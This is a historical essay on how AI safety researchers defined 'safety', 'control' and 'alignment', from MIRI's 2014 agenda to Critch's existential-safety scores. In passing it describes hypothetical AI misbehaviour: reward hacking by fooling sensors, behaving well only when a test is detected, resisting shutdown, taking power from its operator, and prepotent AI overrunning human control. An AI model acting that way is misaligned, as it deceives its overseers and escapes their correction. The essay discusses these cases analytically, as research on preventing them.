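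Krueger thinks the effort partly succeeded. His evidence is that Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the British government's AI safety institute, called his own work "AI safety" but not "AI existential safety". But Krueger also wrote in his 2021 PhD thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common name for technical work on existential risk. People worried about extinction had evidently kept using the phrase in their own sense while other researchers adopted the broader one.

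### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

In July 2016, a month after "Concrete Problems", MIRI published its own agenda for machine learning. In a talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, MIRI explained the agenda by saying that future general AI might plausibly have a lot in common with the machine-learning systems of the time, so it made sense to ask how to make such systems act as intended.

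Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* what design principles could ensure that a system's behavior is "aligned with the interests of the operators", whereas the title of MIRI's 2014 agenda had referred to human interests. An operator's interests may conflict with everyone else's, which they addressed only briefly by adding that AI should not pose "risks to society at large". They also switched between operators' interests and intentions, although people sometimes intend things that are bad for them. Duck of Minerva pointed out in January 2017 that AI researchers focused on the user's values, a focus already present in MIRI's published wording.

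The two agendas have a lot in common, partly because of Christiano, whom Taylor and colleagues thank for "seeding many of the initial ideas".

| Amodei and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Impact measures | Very similar |
| Reward hacking | Generalizable environmental goals | MIRI blames goals defined by what the sensors report |
| Scalable oversight | Informed oversight | Feedback is expensive, or the AI may be deceptive |
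| Distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification | MIRI considers the technical challenge the same |
| Safe exploration | None | |
| None | Robust human imitation | |
| None | Conservative concepts | |
| None | Mild optimization | |
| None | Averting instrumental incentives | "Concrete Problems" mentions shutdown in passing |

Even where the topics matched, MIRI often assumed a more dangerous machine. To discuss oversight, Taylor and colleagues imagined a program that writes novels. It could be less intelligent than its human judge and still get away with plagiarism, because rewording a book is easier than detecting the copying. Christiano had suggested training such a program to submit a report with each novel, such as a list of the books it had copied from. But it was unclear what a report should contain if the program might cheat in ways nobody had thought of.

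Taylor and colleagues illustrated reward hacking with an AI whose job is to make sure someone gets lunch. It might learn the goal from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food arrives. The AI could fool the camera with a printed picture of a sandwich and the scale with a rock of the right weight, and it might find a way to trick the person too. The researchers doubted that better sensors would be enough against a highly capable system. They wanted the AI's goal to be about whether there was actually a sandwich in the room. This is a simpler version of the diamond problem in MIRI's 2014 agenda.

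Three of the topics that only MIRI covered are about systems that pursue a goal too well. An AI with a conservative concept of a screwdriver would make ordinary screwdrivers rather than tiny ones that technically qualify and cost less. Mild optimization means not trying too hard. An AI told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips, with a 99.9% chance of success, might accept the first plan it considers, and that plan could be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. Taylor had proposed an AI that picks at random from, say, the best 1% of its possible actions. For this to work, designers have to define a range of actions in which a random choice is safe and the top 1% still achieve the goal.

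"Averting instrumental incentives" means removing the reasons Omohundro had described for an AI to protect itself and gather resources. One approach was to make the AI uncertain about its goal, so that it would defer to people. Taylor and colleagues warned that the danger would return as soon as such an AI became confident in the wrong goal. If it concluded that people ultimately value only the sensation of pleasure, it might try to put as many people as possible on opiates.

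The remaining topic, robust human imitation, would give an AI the objective of doing what a trusted person would have done with some time to think. It is hard to state this objective so that the AI gains nothing by, for example, operating on the person's brain to learn what they would have done. Safe exploration is the only one of the five concrete problems missing from MIRI's list. It may be missing because it deals with mistakes made from lack of knowledge, such as a robot putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, while MIRI was mainly worried about very knowledgeable machines.

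The agendas differ most in how they treat systems far more capable than those of 2016. Taylor and colleagues considered a method unsatisfactory in the long run if it would fail once the AI learned some discoverable fact or thought of some strategy. Yudkowsky had set nearly the same condition for Friendly AI in 2001. Taylor and colleagues had in mind guarantees that a system would make "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, and did not consider a method good enough if it was right about 95% of the time. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments on existing systems and hoped the results would remain useful as AI improved.

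Each approach had an obvious weakness. Researchers could put obstacles in a toy environment and find out within weeks whether a program avoided them, but as Amodei and colleagues' own remark about tripwires suggests, a more capable system might behave well only because it had detected the test. MIRI's standard was meant to exclude methods that work for a while and then fail, but few methods came near meeting it. The best candidate for the first topic on MIRI's list was a type of algorithm that asks a person whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree. It makes no critical errors under certain conditions, including that one of its hypotheses is correct, but efficient versions existed only for very simple sets of hypotheses.

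MIRI still used the word "safety". Taylor and colleagues referred readers to Russell, Dewey and Tegmark for a general overview of "AI safety" that covered near-term and long-term issues in several disciplines. They called the problem they were working on "AI alignment".

### Christiano's ordering

In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, Christiano (November 2016) ordered the three terms from broadest to narrowest. "AI safety" covers the risks posed by AI, especially powerful AI. "AI control" is the part of safety concerned with getting AI systems to try to do the right thing. According to a comment on LessWrong, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, he wanted such systems not to "competently pursue the wrong thing". "Value alignment", the narrowest term, means working out how to build AI that shares human preferences.

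The word "competently" distinguishes between some of the problems in the paper Christiano had co-written five months earlier. A robot that puts a wet mop in an outlet is making a mistake, which is a safety problem but probably not a control problem. A robot that covers up a mess to avoid seeing it is competently pursuing the wrong thing, which is a control problem. Value alignment would include working out whether the owner considers a pile of old newspapers a mess.

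MIRI and Christiano used "alignment" differently, even though Christiano had helped inspire MIRI's agenda. He classified much of the damage-limiting work that Taylor and colleagues called alignment as "control", and kept "value alignment" for something closer to Russell's original problem.

Christiano's ordering partly supports the common account of why the name changed. By the end of 2016, "safety" was too broad for the problem he cared about most, and he wanted a narrower word. But he chose "control", which MIRI and Russell had both rejected two years earlier. His blog was also called "AI Control", and it was not until 2018 that he defined "alignment" as the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants.

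## Christiano's narrower definition and the spread of "alignment", 2017–2018

Christiano stopped saying "AI control" in 2017 because other people disliked the phrase. That year Bensinger started an email thread with about a dozen people who often used the word "alignment", many of them at MIRI, and suggested using "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem". He thought most of them more or less did this already. Christiano had no strong feelings about terminology, so he accepted the consensus and renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment". The new name also covers his older posts, so a bibliography lists his November 2016 ordering of "safety", "control" and "alignment" under a blog title he adopted later.

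The people on the thread did not settle on one meaning. Bensinger later explained that he had been thinking only of the difficulty of getting an AI to act in the interests of the people who build it. He wanted to leave out another difficulty Bostrom discussed, that of getting those builders to act in the interests of their sponsors. Christiano already used "control" in the same limited way, so he thought he was changing little more than the label. As a compromise, someone on the thread proposed to define the term as coping with an AI that is not trying to do what people want, either by fixing its incentives or by limiting the damage. Keeping an AI in a sealed box would count as limiting the damage under this definition, but it would not count under the one Christiano published the next year.

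Bensinger also explained why he did not use "AI safety" or "beneficial AI". He wanted a term that kept attention on the design of the system, so researchers could discuss engineering without getting drawn into debates about bad actors, relations between groups, or ordinary machine ethics. He wrote that the alternatives did not work well because people commonly used them to include "things like misuse risk".

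### Trying to do what H wants

In the spring of 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long written about AI and philosophy on LessWrong, complained that Christiano rarely defined "alignment". He argued that readers who had learned the word from MIRI would assume Christiano meant something much broader. If Christiano wrote that many people favored a certain approach to alignment, these readers would think the approach was supposed to solve far more problems than he had in mind. Wei Dai advised him to pick another term, or at least to explain his concept in a post and link to it whenever he used the word.

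In his April 7 post *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) defined an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared A to a human assistant who is doing their best for H. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook an action's bad side effect, or not know that H would mind it. The assistant may also build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. None of these mistakes makes the assistant less aligned, because Christiano's definition concerns motives. Greater knowledge or ability would improve the assistant's work without making the assistant more aligned.

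Christiano had already partly separated motive from ability in the 2015 essay on Arbital, where he defined AI control as getting AI systems to do what people want "to the best of their abilities". The later definition goes further, since it only requires the AI to try.

In Christiano's example of an honest mistake, A thinks H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers would distinguish two readings of the claim that A is trying to do what H wants. On the *de re* reading, the claim is false, because the particular thing H wants is oranges and A is not trying to buy them. On the *de dicto* reading, it is true, because A's aim is to do whatever H wants. Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading, so A is aligned even though it buys the wrong fruit.

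A should also care about finding out what H wants. Before leaving for the store, it should decide whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be. It can also misjudge whether to ask and still be aligned.

Christiano left two things out of the alignment problem, one of which was containment. He explained that the control problem is about coping with an AI whose preferences may differ from its operator's, and that alignment is one approach to it, avoiding the difference altogether. A very secure box helps with control but has nothing to do with alignment. Bostrom had made much the same distinction between capability control and motivation selection.

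The other was working out what is right. An aligned AI would try to do that for itself and, like a person, might fail. But the boundary is not sharp, because Christiano also said that part of the alignment problem is clarifying the meaning of "what H wants" well enough to build an AI around it.

An AI can also behave alarmingly and still count as aligned under this definition. In a discussion with critics, Christiano imagined giving an AI an indirect definition of his long-term values and having it pursue those values effectively. He thought it would probably take power from him in the short term, to expand faster and keep him safe. He would call that AI aligned, but not "corrigible", the usual term for an AI that lets people correct it.

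Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise". He hoped that it corresponded to some more exact concept, but thought researchers might not find out until they had made a lot of progress. The word "trying" is a problem because nobody knows how to tell what an AI system's motives are. A system is not necessarily trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded, just as people do not try to have as many descendants as possible even though evolution selected them for reproductive fitness. He considered "what H wants" even harder to pin down. The definition also stops making sense for an assistant too simple to recognize H, which is neither aligned nor unaligned.

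Wei Dai asked for a more formal definition. He suggested calling an AI "X% aligned" if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. He thought an AI could be so wrong about a person's values that no one would say it was trying to do what that person wants, but he could not tell where Christiano would draw the line. Dai's definition would have provided a line, but it judged the AI by its results, which Christiano was trying to avoid.

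Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, made the best case for the vague definition. Researchers had usually divided the problem into defining the right behavior and getting an AI to produce it. A small error in defining the behavior can then be disastrous, because a powerful AI will exploit it. Shah preferred to divide the problem into motivation and competence. An AI that is trying to help will still make mistakes, but they are much less likely to cause human extinction. He also pointed out that people already manage the motivation part. He could imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who knew the best way to achieve all his goals. He admitted that the approach was informal and that few people had worked on it, so it might lead nowhere.

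### The dispute with Wei Dai

The Alignment Forum, a new website for researchers, republished Christiano's post that November, and Wei Dai renewed his objections in the comments. His simplest argument was that the broad sense of "alignment" should have priority because MIRI had used it first. He cited Arbital's definition, which was about producing good outcomes, and pointed out that "Friendly AI" had also included the question of what people truly value.

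Christiano replied that MIRI's first definition, from 2014, was about an AI that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he considered basically the same as his own. He added that nearly all the topics Arbital listed under alignment fitted the narrow meaning, and that everyone kept using the analogy of pointing an AI in the right direction. He thought MIRI had chosen a name that suggested pointing and then defined the field as whatever was important.

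Wei Dai disputed that the two definitions matched. If H is mistaken about H's own values and wants something harmful, an AI that tries to provide it is aligned in Christiano's sense but is not pursuing a beneficial goal. Christiano answered that by "want" he meant an idealized kind of wanting, and that "truly" only added emphasis. This removes much of the disagreement, but it requires readers to take "want" in an unusual sense. As Wei Dai said, people normally use the word for what someone currently thinks they want.

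Each of them was partly right about the history. Christiano had dated the Arbital page too late, and he acknowledged in 2023 that its broad definition came before his narrow one. But he agreed only that some people had used the word broadly, not that it had clearly had a broad meaning. Usage at the time supports him. Taylor et al. wrote in 2016 about aligning systems with "their designers' intentions". Bensinger told Christiano in the spring of 2018 that he thought of alignment as using AGI for some ambitious purposes without inadvertently causing anything terrible by the operators' own standards. He deliberately left out disagreements between people about values. So Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, was not using Arbital's definition either, although his was more demanding than Christiano's because he thought alignment should keep a moral error by the developers from automatically becoming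 a catastrophe.

Wei Dai cared more about which problems would get attention. He thought that Christiano's definition moved some crucial ones out of "alignment", which implied that they mattered less. His main example was the corruption of human values by AI systems that mean well. Such systems might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. They might invent entertainment far more addictive than video games or social media. When asked for ethical advice, they might sincerely offer wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. An AI aligned with one person could also endanger others, because it would help that person manipulate them for gain.

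Shah thought that problems like Alice's would mostly require changing what people do and agree to, rather than how they build AI. He suspected that he and Wei Dai were discussing different questions. Wei Dai was asking how to make the future go well, and Shah was asking how to get AI systems to do what people want.

Christiano agreed that the corruption of values was a real problem but considered it less urgent. He roughly estimated the chance that AI would become solidly superhuman within 20 years at more than one in three, and guessed that failures of alignment would then destroy about 20% of the value of the future. Multiplying the two and dividing by 20 years gives a loss of about 0.3% a year. He thought that work on how values change might be ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment.

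The two risks looked about equal to Wei Dai, who put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived that soon. He estimated that about 20 people were working full-time on the motives of AI and nobody on the corruption of values. He argued that even a risk ten times smaller would deserve two full-time people. Christiano disagreed with him about the size of the risk but was happy with that ratio and said he would gladly fund such work.

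He also conceded that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research. At first he said he should not have called the excluded problems "much less urgent" in his post. On reflection he decided the phrase basically expressed what he meant, and it is still in the post.

Christiano objected to the broad definition mainly because it excluded almost nothing. An AI that predicts the world better will probably produce better outcomes, so work on improving predictions could count as alignment research. Wei Dai thought that it did, at least for predictions that could lead to an existential catastrophe if the AI got them wrong. Christiano said that a definition was useless if it could not separate alignment from general improvements in AI. In 2023 he argued more forcefully that the broad definition would include AI ethics, efforts to distribute the benefits of AI more fairly,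 and any increase in AI's abilities that someone believed would turn out well, so "pretty much everyone would think their work counts as alignment". He added that anyone who defined the word that way had no right to complain when its meaning drifted.

This is a serious problem for a definition based on good outcomes, because people have to agree on what produces good outcomes before they can agree on what the field is. Wei Dai suggested limiting the field to problems that AI makes much worse and problems that the design of AI could help to solve. That would exclude many problems, but not AI ethics.

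Wei Dai and Christiano came close to agreeing on names. Wei Dai suggested keeping "AI alignment" for the whole field and calling the narrow problem "AI motivation", a phrase based on Shah's distinction. Christiano objected that most existing uses of "alignment" would then have to change, and that "motivation" made AI sound too human. He offered "beneficial AI" as the broad term and "AI alignment" as the narrow one. Wei Dai thought this was the best choice on its merits, if everyone would switch together.

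According to Wei Dai, Christiano began to call his own problem "intent alignment", so readers could at least tell that he meant something specific. But the old usage survived, and Christiano later went back to defining plain "AI alignment" as building systems that try to do what their operators want. In a comment on *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bensinger still considered "AI alignment" a good name for the technical side of getting good outcomes from AI. He called it imperfect because it conflicted with both Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment".

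### A prize, a newsletter and a forum

By then the word was spreading without an agreed definition. On November 3, 2017, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) announced the AI Alignment Prize, offering $5,000 for new work published by the end of the year. Christiano funded it and was the final judge. Mowshowitz and Slepnev described alignment as ensuring that a future AI smarter than people would have goals aligned with humanity's, and they welcomed research on related social, economic and political issues. Christiano's 2018 definition excludes such research.

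At the time, Christiano was using a broader definition. The announcement linked to his list of suggested topics, *AI alignment topics*, which defined alignment as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". Wei Dai later quoted it back to him. One suggested topic was how to define the right behavior for an AI. But another item on the list anticipates the 2018 post. Christiano wanted to find properties that would carry over from simple AI systems to larger ones built out of them, and he was especially interested in properties like "not evil" rather than "aligned with human interests".

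The prize lasted until 2019. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* records that the first round attracted 40 entries and paid out $15,000, three times the advertised amount. The fourth and last round attracted 10 entries. One winner of that round was Alex Turner, a former intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research center at Berkeley. His paper was about penalizing an AI for its impact on the world, a topic that "Concrete Problems" had listed under safety and MIRI under alignment. CHAI (2019) congratulated him on winning the "AI alignment prize" and said it was for work in "the field of AI safety".

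Shah sent the first issue of his Alignment Newsletter to himself and one test recipient on April 9, 2018, two days after Christiano's post. A year later it had 889 subscribers (Shah, 2019, *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective*), and he was better known for it than for anything else he had done. EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* describes it as a weekly summary of new research relevant to AI alignment, with opinions. But *Rohin Shah Publishes One Year Retrospective on the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), a notice from his own research center, CHAI, said that it summarized papers "related to AI safety".

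The Alignment Forum opened in a test version on July 10, 2018, and launched fully on October 29, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015 and which Arnold (2018) described as a place for technical discussion of "AI safety". "Agent foundations" was MIRI's name for its mathematical approach, and the founders of the new site wanted to bring in people who worked differently. Arnold explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that agent foundations was only one way of thinking about alignment, and that researchers with other approaches needed to be in touch with one another. The broader term "alignment" therefore replaced "agent foundations" in the forum's name, not "safety".

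The Forum gave researchers from several organizations a shared site with "alignment" in its name. It began with 50 to 100 members from MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and similar groups. Only members could post there, but anyone could comment on copies of the posts on LessWrong. When the founders surveyed 34 people invited to the test version, the respondents wanted machine-learning research of the kind done at OpenAI and DeepMind (4.2 on a five-point scale) almost as much as theory of the kind done at MIRI (4.4). In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, a guest post on MIRI's website, Habryka (2018) said that a central aim was to make it easier for newcomers to start doing alignment research. The site launched with introductory series by researchers at MIRI and CHAI, and anyone who entered the field through them would have encountered it under the name "alignment".

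DeepMind researchers adopted the word in November 2018 but gave it yet another meaning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defined the "agent alignment problem" as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". The paper proposed that a user give feedback on an agent's behavior. A program would learn from this feedback to predict what the user would approve of, and the agent would learn to increase the score that the program predicts. The user could then train an agent to do things the user cannot, as long as judging the result is easier than producing it. If the results were too complicated for the user to judge alone, agents trained earlier in the same way could help.

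This definition is about behavior, while Christiano's is about motives. An agent that buys apples for someone who wanted oranges would be aligned by Christiano's definition but not by DeepMind's. Leike and colleagues also wrote that a more capable agent might be more aligned because it would be better at avoiding unsafe situations, whereas on Christiano's account ability cannot make an assistant more aligned. Like Christiano, they set aside the question of whose preferences should count, and they considered only one agent and one user.

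They also applied the word to ordinary software, observing that the standard score for machine translation is not aligned with what people want, since programs that directly optimize the score produce poor translations. They presented their work as selecting problems from "the field of AI safety", of which alignment was one part.

The word kept spreading. Wikipedia editors renamed their coverage of "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, and that October Brian Christian published a popular book, *The Alignment Problem*.

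### Did "safety" become too broad?

MIRI chose "alignment" nineteen months before Amodei and colleagues published "Concrete Problems", so the common account, that self-driving cars and biased software made "safety" too broad, cannot explain its choice. That account does not fit Christiano's change either, because he gave up the term "control", not "safety".

Bensinger's 2017 emails are the best evidence for the common account, because they show that by then he considered "AI safety" too broad. But his example was misuse, which is not a minor or everyday problem, since someone might use an advanced AI to design a plague. A term can be too broad in more than one way. In the common account, researchers wanted to separate catastrophes from lesser harms, such as those involving self-driving cars, whereas Bensinger wanted to separate engineering from politics and moral philosophy.

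The prize fits the common account better. Mowshowitz and Slepnev said they were not interested in research on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems, which they called "also understudied", except where it bore on AI smarter than people. The common account would predict this distinction, and they used the word "alignment" to mark it. But they did not say they chose the word because "safety" failed to make the distinction. The Forum's founders gave a different reason for their name, and Leike and colleagues treated alignment as part of safety, not a replacement for it.

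In February 2023, Krueger, who had worked on the DeepMind paper as an intern, gave a version of the common account that depends less on what anyone said at the time. He called "alignment" a rebranding of the community that worried about existential risk. He recalled that nearly everyone in it had used "AI safety" to mean existential safety, until mainstream acceptance diluted and confused the term and they needed a new one.

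Others disagreed. One participant in the same discussion had the impression that "AI alignment" had meant existential safety from the start, which would make it perhaps a bad name but not a rebranding. Christiano, however, wrote that there was never a time when "alignment" meant that AI doesn't kill everyone, because Russell, MIRI and he had all defined it as something broader. He blamed "a community being bad at defining and using terms" rather than outsiders corrupting a clear term.

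Krueger's order of events is wrong for MIRI but more believable for 2017 and 2018, when people in the community used "alignment" in the names of a prize, a newsletter and a forum. Christiano is right about the definitions, none of which mentions extinction. But a community can identify itself by a word whose definition leaves out its main concern. The founders of the Alignment Forum wrote, as quoted on the EA Forum, that their first priority was "obviously to avert catastrophic outcomes from unaligned Artificial Intelligence". People could tell from the word which community they were dealing with, and this is the strongest part of Krueger's account.

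The evidence that people adopted "alignment" because "safety" had been diluted is weaker, since it is late or secondhand. One LessWrong user recalled seeing Yudkowsky and Ben Pace, one of the Forum's developers, tell people that "AI alignment" was the preferred term. The user's interpretation was that they preferred it because "AI safety" now covered other ethical and security concerns. In the 2023 discussion, one participant complained that "AI safety" in practice often meant self-driving cars. Another replied that this might have been true four years earlier (around 2019), but that leading laboratories now did little work on self-driving cars. If so, the association was strongest at about the time "alignment" was catching on, and probably helped the new term spread. But a teacher at Smith College who covered the subject in an economics course preferred "AI safety", because students who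 had never heard of the problem could tell what the term meant.

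## "AGI safety" and "existential safety" as alternatives, 2018–2023

As "alignment" spread, some researchers kept the word "safety" and added a qualifier. "AGI safety" limits the subject to one kind of machine, artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental tasks. "Existential safety" limits it to one kind of harm. Many people work on both, but either problem can occur without the other. A fairly narrow program might help cause human extinction, and an AGI might cause an accident that kills one person.

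### A name for a kind of machine

By May 2018 there was enough research on "AGI safety" for Everitt, Lea and Hutter to survey it in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. They contrasted AGI with the AI of the time, which could do only narrow sets of tasks. They defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition Hutter had developed years earlier with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. By this definition, a program that plays superb chess but does nothing else is not very intelligent.

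The definition also explains why AGI might need its own safety research. The more intelligent an agent is, the more control it has over the parts of the world that affect its goals. A chess program can beat its owner at chess, but the owner can still unplug the computer. Everitt and colleagues expected an AGI more intelligent than humans to win if its goals conflicted with human goals. They admitted that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, if ever, and the surveys of researchers they cited gave median dates between 2040 and 2061. But they pointed out that a city may put up earthquake-safe buildings even if an earthquake is fairly unlikely.

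Deciding which research belonged to the field was harder. Everitt and colleagues counted "Concrete Problems", which used a cleaning robot as its example, and a 2017 DeepMind agenda, describing both as attempts to bring "lofty" AGI problems down to concrete machine learning. They remarked that the connection to AGI had "all but vanished" in another agenda, from Berkeley. So a study of a very simple program could be AGI safety research, as long as the problem it studied would also come up in an AGI. They also included the legal, economic, political and military consequences of AGI, although they found that only the Future of Life Institute's agenda was broad enough to cover these.

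The name "AGI safety" caught on at DeepMind in particular. In a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, Critch described the groups at DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI as "AGI-safety-oriented", and Google DeepMind was still using the phrase in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). But DeepMind researchers also called their field "AI safety", as Leike and colleagues did in their 2018 paper on reward modeling.

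Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about AGI modeled on the brain, uses "AGI safety" in a stricter sense, to mean preventing accidents. By his definition, if an evil person uses an AGI to kill everyone, that still counts as successful AGI safety, because the AGI did what it was supposed to do. Byrnes concedes that this sounds "rather odd", but he thinks it follows normal usage in other fields. "Nuclear weapons safety", for example, doesn't include preventing a deliberate, authorized launch. He considers deliberate misuse of AGI a real problem, but thinks it should have another name.

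The comparison works as a point about language, and it separates two jobs that call for different skills. Someone who can stop a warhead from exploding when it falls off a truck may not know how to prevent a war. However, the comparison assumes that every disaster is either an accident or somebody's decision. Thousands of AI systems could all work as intended and together cause a disaster that none of their owners chose, and it isn't obvious which side of Byrnes's line that would fall on.

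Another defender of "AGI safety", in a discussion on LessWrong, called it "plausibly the least bad option" and objected to "alignment" for two reasons. People used that word for getting very weak AI systems to follow instructions. They also took it to mean giving an AI the values of a person or of humanity, which seemed to exclude research on AIs built for one limited task or on testing an AI in a sealed environment. Byrnes defined "aligned" loosely enough to include AIs built for a limited task. If a designer wants an AGI that only cares about designing a better solar cell, and gets one, Byrnes calls it aligned, although it doesn't share anyone's values.

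According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably in a 2022 overview of the field, but acknowledged that "AI safety" is vague enough to mean other things.

### "Existential safety" and prepotent AI

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) started from the harm they wanted to prevent, human extinction, and considered how each of 29 areas of AI research might help prevent it. They limited themselves to extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone wants to avoid it, whereas people might never agree on which other futures would be comparably bad.

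In 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length, even though they cited MIRI's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. One reason they gave, citing "Concrete Problems", was that most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems of safety and ethics, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of those problems to be concrete. This fits Krueger's later account of how "AI safety" became respectable, but it is hardly independent evidence, since he co-wrote the earlier explanation. He and Critch called the overlap with smaller problems "a feature, not a bug" because it made collaboration easier.

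Critch and Krueger saw existential safety as more than ordinary safety with higher stakes. They considered the AI of 2020 too limited to threaten humanity. Methods for making self-driving cars safe might carry over to more powerful systems, but those that didn't could create a false sense of security. They also thought that existential safety might depend on AI ethics. Researchers do not usually count an unfair or unaccountable program as a safety problem, because it doesn't physically endanger anyone. But human institutions can become a danger to the public if nobody governs them ethically, and Critch and Krueger expected the same of powerful AI.

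They also avoided building their argument on superintelligence or AGI, and introduced the term "prepotent" instead. An AI technology is prepotent if it meets two conditions:

1. Deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
2. No group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should.

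An AI might become prepotent by being better at science and engineering than all the world's experts together. It might also copy itself and use up resources too quickly for civilization to respond, much as a virus can kill a large animal by getting past its immune system, without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. A third route is manipulation. Critch and Krueger's example was the Holocaust, which they attributed largely to the influence of one man's words.

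Critch and Krueger linked prepotence to extinction with what they called the Human Fragility Argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and temperatures and air pressure within a narrow range, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. Most ways of transforming the Earth would therefore make it uninhabitable for people, and a prepotent AI by definition transforms the Earth unstoppably. Without a serious effort to make it safe, such an AI would probably kill everyone as a side effect. Critch and Krueger did not estimate how much effort would be enough or claim that anyone would build a prepotent AI, and they asked why people shouldn't build highly beneficial AI that is not prepotent.

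Unlike most arguments Bostrom and MIRI had made, this one does not require the AI to have goals. It is weaker where it treats a prepotent AI as though someone had picked it at random, since people would presumably try to choose a technology that keeps the air breathable. Critch and Krueger acknowledged this and said the danger depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety.

They did use the word "misaligned", but in an unusual way. They described alignment in general as getting an AI to behave well by the values of a person, an institution or humanity, but they called a prepotent AI misaligned only if humanity could not survive it. By that standard, an AI that kept everyone alive in comfortable cages forever would not be misaligned. They suggested that "unsurvivable AI" might be a better term for the deadly systems in other contexts, but it would have been clearer in this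 one too.

### From one person and one machine to many

Critch and Krueger thought that most technical research on catastrophic risk, whatever its name, was about a single person and a single AI system. They described the relationship between people and AI as delegation, in which people hand a task over to a machine. For this to go well, people have to understand what the machine will do, and be able to instruct it and regain control if the instructions fail. They called delegation from one person or unified institution to one AI system "single/single". "Single/multi" means one person with several systems, "multi/single" several people sharing one system, and "multi/multi" many of both.

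They expected that single/single delegation would not last long once it worked. Outsiders would want a share in controlling any powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could make money by selling copies, and rivals would try to build their own. The world would then have many powerful systems serving many people, and a solution for one person and one machine would not guarantee that this went well.

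Critch and Krueger gave both sides of the question of whether anyone needs to prepare for this in advance. They cited the Montreal Protocol as a reason for optimism, because countries fully signed it only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer. Their reason for pessimism was the "flash crash" in financial markets on May 6, 2010, which was set off by trading programs belonging to competing firms. They also asked readers to imagine that in ten years half of all people could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance very quickly, but the economy might also produce pollution very quickly, and many people might try to seize power while everything was changing. Critch and Krueger did not predict which would happen, but thought it wise to study the problem before the world became unstable.

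In their most developed example, idealistic people set up companies run entirely by AI in finance or manufacturing, hoping to make these industries more transparent or efficient. Similar companies might later take over mining, oil drilling and forestry. If all these companies could supply one another with everything they needed, they would no longer have to trade with people, and people would lose their means of influencing them. The waste and resource use of such an economy would then be dangerous according to the Human Fragility Argument, and no single developer would have been responsible for making the whole economy safe.

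### Critch's definitions

After *ARCHES*, Critch discussed the need for more accurate terms in *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*. According to one listener's notes, he said that the phrase "AI safety" by itself was a bait-and-switch both for people who cared about present-day problems and for people who cared about extinction.

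In his post on the Alignment Forum, Critch complained that the site he was writing for treated "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" as near-synonyms. He defined them as follows:

- AI safety is getting AI systems to avoid risks in general, and includes the safety of both self-driving cars and superintelligences.
- AI alignment is getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. It is "intent alignment" if the system only has to try and "impact alignment" if it has to succeed.
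- AI existential safety is preventing AI from posing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance".

The last definition is broader than the one in *ARCHES* because it includes futures in which people survive but something just as bad happens to them.

Critch wanted definitions with "staying power" that would survive once the words became popular, so he kept close to ordinary English. He thought it was hopeless to insist that "AI safety" always meant existential safety, since outsiders would naturally use it for cars. "Alignment" had a fairly clear technical meaning that AI researchers already gravitated toward, and he considered it relatively unlikely to drift. He knew the word was also used more broadly, to mean developing AI in ways that fit human values in general. But he thought democratic governments were already working on roughly that,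 and that "humanitarian AI governance" would be a clearer name for it.

He argued that researchers working on alignment, meaning getting a system to do what its user asks, and researchers trying to prevent extinction each deserved their own word. Alignment is useful for many reasons, and he thought neither group should have to use a name that "secretly" meant the other's goal.

### The scores

About half of Critch's motivation for the post was his concern that progress in alignment would not be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. To show what he meant, he scored ten areas of research by how much further work on each would help existential safety. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had not tried to defer to other researchers.

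| Research area | Critch's score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 | Mostly helps companies release more AI sooner |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | Mostly helps companies sell products and advertisements |
| Training many AI systems together | 2/10 | Likely to produce fleets of machines that endanger society |
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | Valuable if well aimed, but open to misuse |
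| Minimizing side effects | 4/10 | Focuses on accidents more than on harm to outsiders |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | Makes researchers think about real people |
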